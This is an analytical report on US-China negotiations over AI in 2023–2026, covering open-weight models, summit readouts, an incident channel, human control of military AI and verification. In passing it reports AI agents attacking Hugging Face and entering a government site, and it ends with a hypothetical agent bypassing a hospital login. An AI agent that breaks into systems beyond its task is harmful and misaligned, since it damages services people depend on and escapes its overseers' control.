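Keeping an AI model from others can be useful even if it lasts only a few months. If defenders get a powerful hacking model before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, as American banks were doing with Mythos. Governments hoped to keep nuclear weapons from most countries permanently, but with AI they may only be able to delay access, and they would have to do so again for each new model.

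### Open-weight models

Once a model's parameters are published, outsiders can remove its safeguards, which immediately ends any head start. Chinese companies have published many of their best models, while the leading American developers mostly sell access to theirs. The Straits Times describes a worry in Washington that Chinese open-weight models are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost. If a protocol covered only the closed models of a few American companies, criminals could still use the best published Chinese model, and would be only about as far behind the frontier as that model is.

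Keeping American models closed does not fully protect their capabilities either, because other developers can imitate a closed model through distillation, which means training a new model on that model's answers. Bessent called this "a polite scientific word for steal". On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies might have done so "with Chinese government awareness". If the accusation is true, capabilities can pass from a closed American model to a Chinese company and then, once that company publishes its own model, to everyone.

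China gains influence by publishing its AI models. Foreign companies and governments that build on them become familiar with Chinese technology, and Chinese public figures can present their country as generous. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank in Beijing, told a conference in Malaysia that the world should free itself from American attempts to dominate AI, and contrasted China's open approach with America's closed one. Gao does not speak for the government, but Xi made a similar offer to developing countries in July. He promised training and cooperation but did not specifically promise models.

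American officials want more open models, too. Bessent told the House committee that large laboratories must not capture the regulators, and he called for more open-source and open AI to spread access. He did not explain in the reported remarks how this would fit with keeping the most powerful models from non-state actors. The two aims are compatible if developers publish only models too weak to be dangerous, but somebody would have to decide which models those were, and an American company would be reluctant to hold back stronger models while its Chinese competitors published theirs.

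By early December neither government had publicly moved to stop developers from publishing their models' parameters. The American export directive in June concerned two closed models, and Concordia AI did not expect China's new export controls to end publication.

Each government has reasons to wait for the other to restrict open models first. If only Chinese developers stopped publishing them, their users would switch to American open models, which criminals could still download. The same would happen in reverse if only American developers stopped. Both countries might be safer if neither published a model that could break into banks, but whichever stopped first would lose influence.

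Coe and Vaynman's history suggests when this might change. The superpowers stopped sharing nuclear weapons with client states after doing so had caused problems for the superpowers themselves. Beijing would have a similar reason to restrict publication if criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack Chinese banks or hospitals. The restriction could apply only to later models, because the published one would remain permanently available.

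### What China offers other countries

In public, China argues for wider access to AI under international rules. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump had left before the leaders met, and his government had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

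Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The next day Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and proposed cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security or putting their own security above that of others.

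Xi has presented WAICO to poorer countries as a response to their call for a share in AI. Agreeing with Trump to keep the best systems from them would be awkward for him, because it would confirm the suspicion of great-power privilege that WAICO is supposed to dispel. A pact aimed only at terrorists and criminals would be much easier to defend, because every government has an interest in it.

### The United Nations and Trump's refusal

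The United Nations has begun work on a system that includes everyone. A panel of 40 scientists, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel also noted that by the time governments have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act.

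Governments then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). These governments mostly want more AI, so they are unlikely to welcome a system designed to keep it from them.

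The UN cannot impose much on its strongest members. Annalena Baerbock, then president of its General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The UN's new AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft, has a mandate to widen access and build trust but not to regulate.

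At the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully. Business Standard's account has "robust" instead of "globalist", but "globalist" is more likely to be what he said, because it is quoted in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* and the Yonhap report in Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

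Trump's rejection of global AI rules does not rule out a bilateral deal with Beijing. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, and according to China's foreign ministry, Trump also urged cooperation on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump may prefer a deal with China alone because it would not bind him to global rules.

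He is also organising his own partners. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The nine include Britain, Japan, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China now each lead a group that excludes the other. The superpowers also had rival alliances in the 1960s, but they brought their allies into a single treaty.

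### What other countries object to

UN secretary-general António Guterres stated the main objection to a two-power arrangement at the opening of the Shanghai conference in July: AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Countries that had no part in writing the rules would still suffer from an accident, an attack or the loss of jobs. The UN makes a related complaint that countries with advanced AI industries have largely shaped the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

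Dependence is another worry, since the UN panel found that computing power, data and skilled engineers are concentrated in a few firms in a few countries. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans to spread AI to poorer countries could deepen their reliance on those same firms. If Washington and Beijing agreed on who may have advanced models, a country that relied on those firms could not avoid an unwelcome decision by switching suppliers.

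Customers in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight under the June directive, because of a dispute they had no part in. Any government that relied on a closed American model for its hospitals or cyber defences had reason to ask whether Washington might cut off access again.

The cut-off's effect on trust is hard to measure. The 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement about two weeks after the models became available again, but China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so the timing proves little. Xi's complaint about countries that put their own security first could refer to the June episode, but InfoCom connects it with American chip controls. Nine governments still signed the San Francisco declaration in November, which suggests that the cut-off did not drive away America's closest technology partners. They may have signed partly in the hope that partners would be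 spared in any future cut-off.

The episode probably made Chinese open-weight models more attractive. No state can recall these models, which is why security officials dislike them, but a foreign customer who has just lost access to an American model may value that. When Washington withdraws American models to keep them out of the wrong hands, it therefore encourages other countries to adopt models it cannot control.

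The NPT's founders faced a similar problem, and they offered other countries protection and civilian technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. A similar agreement on AI might guarantee other countries reliable access to safer models in return for help in keeping dangerous ones from criminals and terrorists. The United States and China already have much of what such a bargain would need, including models, chips and training. So far they are using these to win partners away from each other, much as the superpowers used nuclear weapons before they began to collude.

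## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. Since November 2023 they have endorsed one international declaration together, held two known rounds of official talks and discussed AI at five meetings between their presidents. Most of the results appear only in readouts, the summaries that each government publishes of its own meetings. Readouts aren't binding, and each government can omit what the other considers the main result. Some of the promises below appear in both governments' accounts, but one is known only from what a single official said on television.

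### Three texts under Biden

On 1 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. They warned that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people failed to control them. They promised to study these risks together, write policies suited to their own countries and meet again. The declaration does not require governments to test or stop any model. The next day, the United States, Britain and several allies backed government testing of new models in a statement that China did not join.

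Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met two weeks later in Woodside, California. The South China Morning Post had reported that they would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government announced such a promise. The White House said only that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Talks open window for cooperation*, 2024). But they produced no joint statement, shared project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the outcomes as modest.

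The two delegations came to discuss different things. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* explains that Washington sent two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. They raised China's actual and potential misuse of AI and wanted to keep lines of communication open. Beijing put its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge because it saw the talks as mainly about relations with the United States. The Chinese side objected to American export controls and resisted discussing the dangers of AI separately from them. Many Chinese experts thought the dangers were distant, whereas the controls were already hurting Chinese companies, and some suspected that Washington was trying to keep China in second place.

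Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later agreed with Chinese officials to hold a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not happen before Biden left office.

The clearest result under Biden came from his last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China included the same point in its summary. These matching statements did not define human control or provide a way to check it. The leaders signed nothing, although Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School writes that they "signed an agreement" (Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*).

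The Lima statement did not require either country to change a weapon or slow a research programme. Keeping a human in nuclear decisions had been American policy since 2022. American officials had been urging China to say the same, and the statement gave them a public commitment from Beijing.

### The lull of 2025

The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. Werbach says the two administrations had different aims. Biden's officials had treated AI as a race that the United States could lead but might never finish, so it made sense to manage the dangers along the way. Trump's officials thought the country could and should win, and subtitled their AI plan "Winning the Race". At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration that the United States refused to sign.

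Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn and made a trade deal that did not cover AI safety. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins its list of Chinese commitments with those on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, retaliation against American chipmakers and access to China's market.

Unofficial contacts continued. As the two presidents met, American and Chinese experts were finishing a dialogue on the digital economy. In a statement published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (2026), they said that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". AI Safety China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume at Davos in January 2026. The following month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks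 at the Munich Security Conference. Zhao and Fu did not speak for the Chinese government, but they were close to it, and they were asking for talks before the US government offered any.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to revive the official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, though the evidence comes mainly from the Chinese side. China's foreign ministry said that the presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). According to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology.

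The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* describes its contents in detail, including 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and access for American beef, but does not list AI. Neither government has published the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent described during the summit.

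### Washington, September 2026

Officials held AI talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The two countries had already met in Geneva more than two years earlier, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the later talks their first AI dialogue. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent AI misuse, according to the Chinese readout described by Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's appeal with Trump's resistance to curbs.

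This time both governments published the results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes at length. The Chinese foreign ministry published an eight-point consensus and a separate statement about terminology, and Mint reports both.

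| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | They agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incident channel | They agreed to set up a bilateral channel "for SI incidents" | They will set up a channel for AI-related incidents |
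| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" and is open to further discussion |

The dialogue and the channel appear in both texts, which makes them the best documented promises on AI between the two governments. The promises commit each side to meet again and to help build a line of communication, but they do not define an incident or set a deadline for one government to warn the other. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents.

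Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term "super intelligence." Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied this, and it still uses "artificial intelligence" in its own statements. Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference does little harm in a fact sheet. But it could cause trouble in a treaty, where one party might argue that the term covers only systems far more capable than people.

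The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). CBS News said the summit produced no major breakthrough, although analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

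In May Bessent talked of spreading American rules to the world, but by November he was describing an exchange from which both governments could learn. Testing before release is the closest thing to restraint that American officials have mentioned in these talks, because a government that tests a model can decide to hold it back. But Bessent proposed only that the two sides compare testing methods, and neither would have to act on a bad result.

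Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rules restrict remote access to certain chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They apply to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Beijing could retaliate by resuming its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, because its suspension of the ban was due to end later that month.

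The cabinet was divided over selling chips to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. Bessent's Treasury helped to draft the new curbs, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Bessent was therefore preparing to discuss shared dangers with Beijing while his department worked to deny it computing power.

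Bessent sees no contradiction in this. After the rule came out, he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington wants China's AI to be less capable, but its methods don't require China's consent or any action by American developers.

Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports two differing expert views. Triolo argues that Chinese officials will find it harder to discuss technical safety with a government that publicly blames their country's progress on loopholes and theft. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening its controls in return for a safety pact. Washington has not offered such a trade. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese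 customers had ordered few. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese readout, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control at all times. In the same readout, Trump named "super intelligence", his preferred term, along with farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. The readout does not mention military decisions.

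Beijing recorded only one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (the wording in Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the plan's contents and timetable are still unspecified and that Beijing's account contains no binding agreement on AI.

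Bessent gave a different account on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

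His wording leaves the scope unclear. He first referred to "any military decisions" but later in the interview said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might let the drone choose as long as a person had approved the operation. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer with ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved but may have no real chance to question it.

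Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces. Congress has not passed them, so no new statute backs the understanding in the United States either.

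The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas the only evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is the word of Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has no authority over the military. His account may well be accurate, since he sat beside Trump at the meeting and Beijing has not publicly contradicted him. But the Chinese government's account of the meeting does not mention Xi making this commitment.

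Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At a White House press conference on 20 November, he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", but also said that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would therefore create "some joint guardrails". An NPR report published by KJZZ calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but adds that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

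Trump also spoke against "globalist" regulation on the day of the meeting, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders as divided. Trump described them as partners the next day. He has not described an actual rule, so either account could prove right.

### What exists in early December

By early December, neither a White House readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor a joint text on AI had become public. Frudd asked the White House about the military agreement but had received no reply when he published.

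The incident channel does not seem to be working yet. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on 19 November that the two sides were due to settle its details within days, but no announcement of a working line is on record. It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue round planned for November. The Korea Times had suggested that the fact sheet's "next exchange" might mean only the meeting between the two presidents. If so, the governments kept their promise, but the technical staff who would have to compare test methods may not have met.

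Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of their time. They still have to finish cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. The action plan could put AI on the agenda, but neither government has said that it will.

### Why the results may be near their limit

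After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. According to VOA's summary, he reasoned that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this kind of competition complicates any cooperation.

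The two governments would have trouble agreeing even on where to set a limit. A limit at today's level would preserve the American lead, and Beijing already suspects that American safety proposals are meant to do that. If the limit took effect only after China had caught up, Washington would have given up its lead. The level might matter less to both governments if they considered the race settled.

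McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Others also set a low standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk was "the low-hanging fruit". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice that would exclude export controls and open-source policy. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation refused to separate the issues this way.

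Events since McGuire spoke mostly support him. The United States issued the chip rule days before a friendly summit and did not withdraw it afterwards. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that the meeting would not change the American decision to compete with China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more pressure for chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January, because Democrats have signalled that they want strict ones.

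The military understanding and the promised guardrails go further than the September texts, so McGuire may have put the limit slightly too low, but so far they exist only as remarks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more hopeful, predicting that a process of at least one to two years will produce several layers of technical exchange and political oversight rather than a single arms-control treaty. McGuire was describing the present relationship, so he and the Asia Society could both be right if it improves.

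### How the record fits the argument about power

The two governments have agreed on subjects that suit leaders who want to keep their authority. No leader wants a machine to start a war on his behalf, or to learn from the news that another country's AI agent has shut down a hospital. To use an incident channel, each government must also be able to find out what its companies' systems have done and speak for them, so it has a reason to demand reports from those companies. To that extent, Washington and Beijing share an interest in government control.

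The shared interest has not led the two countries to restrain AI development. No text from Bletchley to Shenzhen limits how capable a system may become, how much computing power a company may use to train it, or how quickly AI may improve its own successors. The summit texts hardly mention the companies and do not treat powerful developers as a danger to the state, which is the fear Thompson and Smith expected to drive governments.

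Human command of weapons is the part of the record that best fits Tegmark's reasoning, because a president has reasons not to let software decide when to fire a nuclear missile, whatever his rivals do. Agreement would matter more for smaller combat decisions, on which Bessent's wording is vague, because a faster machine might give one side an advantage and each army would want to know that the other was holding back.

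The promise may also depend on the missing limit. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on superintelligence in which he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, requiring a human to approve every attack would give people less control as systems improved, because the human would understand less of what they were approving.

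The lack of agreed limits so far does not prove that none will come. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both, but did not sign their first agreements limiting nuclear arsenals until 1972. The number of nuclear weapons grew enormously in the meantime. An AI agreement reached after a similar delay would probably help less, because a few months can separate one generation of models from the next.

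Another explanation, simpler than the argument about power, is that the two governments agree on whatever requires the fewest concessions. Human control of nuclear weapons was already American policy, and an unfinished channel requires almost nothing of either government. This explanation fits the same facts without assuming that anyone fears losing power. It also accounts for the absence of limits, which is hard to explain with the argument about power. An agreement that required large concessions but protected both governments' authority, such as a shared rule that companies must get permission before a large training run, would be evidence against this explanation.

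### Trade, friendship and fear

There are three other explanations for the timing of the talks. The first is that both governments wanted to steady their trade relations. Every 2026 agenda that included AI has also included tariffs, rare earths and farm goods, and Beijing in particular has a reason to keep Trump talking. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis told Bloomberg. AI talks give Chinese officials another place to complain about chip controls, as they did in Geneva.

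Trade does not explain why AI was on the agenda at all. Trump and Xi made a large trade deal in 2025 that did not cover AI safety, and the Biden administration held AI talks while tightening chip controls. The dialogue also continued after the November chip rule. If Beijing had offered the talks only in return for concessions on chips, one might have expected it to cancel them, or at least to drop AI from Xi's remarks.

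The leaders' rapport has a similar weakness. In Shenzhen, Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport, and hugged him. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in power, The Straits Times reports. Their friendliness has probably helped bring them together three times in a year and made it easier to announce something each time. But Biden and Xi had no such warmth when they produced the Lima statement, the only promise about AI and weapons that both governments have published. Agreements that depend on Trump and Xi getting on are also fragile, because Trump has two years left in office.

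Shock at the incidents of 2026 explains more of the details of what the two governments agreed. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the Treasury and the banks before the May summit. The governments first agreed on an incident channel in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and entered an Australian government site. Triolo's example of what might trigger a warning, an AI agent breaking into systems in either country, closely resembles those cases. Such an agent could do serious damage in either country without either government intending it, and the victim might mistake it for an attack by the other government. That risk gives both governments more reason to want a channel than fear of each other alone would.

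The incidents cannot explain the whole series, because the Bletchley, Geneva and Lima meetings came before them. It is also unclear whether they changed Trump's mind in September, when he agreed to the channel and rejected "brakes" at almost the same time. By the time he spoke of joint guardrails, his party had lost the midterm elections and a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His talk of guardrails may have been meant for American voters as much as for Xi.

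These explanations are compatible and hard to tell apart. The summits gave the two presidents occasions to agree, and the incidents gave them something specific to agree on. AI was a safe subject for both because each wanted to remain in command, but also because the agreements required little of them. The end of the trade truce on 10 January may help to distinguish the explanations. If tariffs rise again and officials still finish the incident channel, fear of AI accidents will look like a stronger motive than trade. If the channel lapses along with the truce, AI was probably always a smaller part of the bargain than trade.

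## What an agreement could contain and how it could be checked

A government can promise another government only what it can make its own companies do. If the United States agreed to warn China about runaway agents, American developers would first have to report them to the US government. For China to agree to a ceiling on training, it would have to know what Alibaba and DeepSeek were training and be able to stop them. Any agreement therefore depends on some government control of AI companies, whatever a government's reasons for wanting it.

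A government needs only oversight of its AI companies to keep a promise to give warnings or compare safety tests, but it needs command over them to enforce a limit on training. It does not need to own them in either case. On paper, China has more of the necessary powers than the United States. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of a company that offers an AI service to the public. But neither Chinese rules nor US law requires an independent evaluator inside a laboratory while a model is in training, though Amodei has proposed this for American companies.

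Government control can also make an agreement harder to check. A rival can learn a lot about a commercial developer by buying access to its models, reading its technical reports and talking to its customers and former employees, but it can do none of this with a secret state programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then built an enormous germ-weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments did not understand its scale until one of its directors defected to Britain in 1989.

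An agreement would therefore be easiest to check if both governments supervised their companies closely but left them in the open market. China's travel restrictions on its engineers make checking harder, and a secret American superintelligence project would too.

### Agreeing on what the words mean

The easiest commitment would be a shared vocabulary for AI risks. Liu Chong proposed one shortly after the September summit, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자' 美에 제안*. He directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Liu wants the two countries to agree on how much autonomy makes an AI system dangerous, which behaviours count as a security incident, and when a growing risk should lead developers to slow or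 stop training. He thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed red lines, so he would have governments adjust their response as the risk changes.

Under Liu's plan, neither country would have to share its models' parameters or change its industrial policy. But he wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed. This would benefit Beijing, since most of the information would flow from the United States, which is ahead, to China, which is trying to catch up.

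Translation causes some of the difficulty. English distinguishes safety, which usually concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attacks, but Chinese uses the word *anquan* for both. Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a commentary from China's state broadcaster, CCTV, says the two countries also mean different things by a "major risk", with the Americans more worried about a catastrophe for humanity and the Chinese about specific harms from AI in use.

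*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the two countries already agree, using 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk they described and the method of governing it. The team then rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

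The study found strong overlap between the United States and China on the need to make AI systems reliable and tell users how they work. Both countries also favoured using AI to improve safety and supported consultation with companies and outside experts. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, testing, outside audits and licensing. It was weak on privacy, liability, disclosure rules and controls on inputs such as data and computing power. The two countries therefore agreed least on measures that a serious agreement would need, because incident warnings depend on disclosure and training limits depend on controlling computing power.

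Even moderate overlap can hide a disagreement, because officials from both countries could truthfully say that they test for chemical dangers while measuring different things. A Chinese state think tank's safety benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content that a model should not produce. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet.

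These ratings depend on judgement. Two researchers rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how consistently its members sorted the passages. The ratings are also out of date. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's order, which Trump has revoked, while Chinese warnings about loss of control have become much more detailed. Four days before Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" in November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

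Agreeing on definitions would reveal little, although a very specific threshold might hint at what a government had seen its own models do. Neither side could gain much by cheating on a definition, but each would try to write one that suited it. Beijing might want "incident" to include the spread of forbidden political content. Unofficial groups have already done some of the work on definitions. According to a 2026 essay collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, the centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to establish an official way of defining urgent safety concerns.

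### Warning each other about incidents

Giving a warning is harder than agreeing on a definition, because a government has to admit that something has gone wrong. Three American analysts suggested to VOA which incidents should trigger a message on the incident channel. Paul Triolo would include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

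Some Chinese proposals are similar. Yuyuan Tantian wants the governments to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one fails to report. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute, suggests in an article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the two countries also rehearse extreme scenarios together. A rehearsal would show whether the officials on duty could reach the right people at the companies. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said in early October that he understood the channel was already operating (CCTV, *中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026), but neither government has announced this.

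### An agent in a hospital network

Chan's example shows what such a channel would have to do. Suppose an American company's agent, while collecting medical statistics, gets around a login page at a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's appointment system then stops working.

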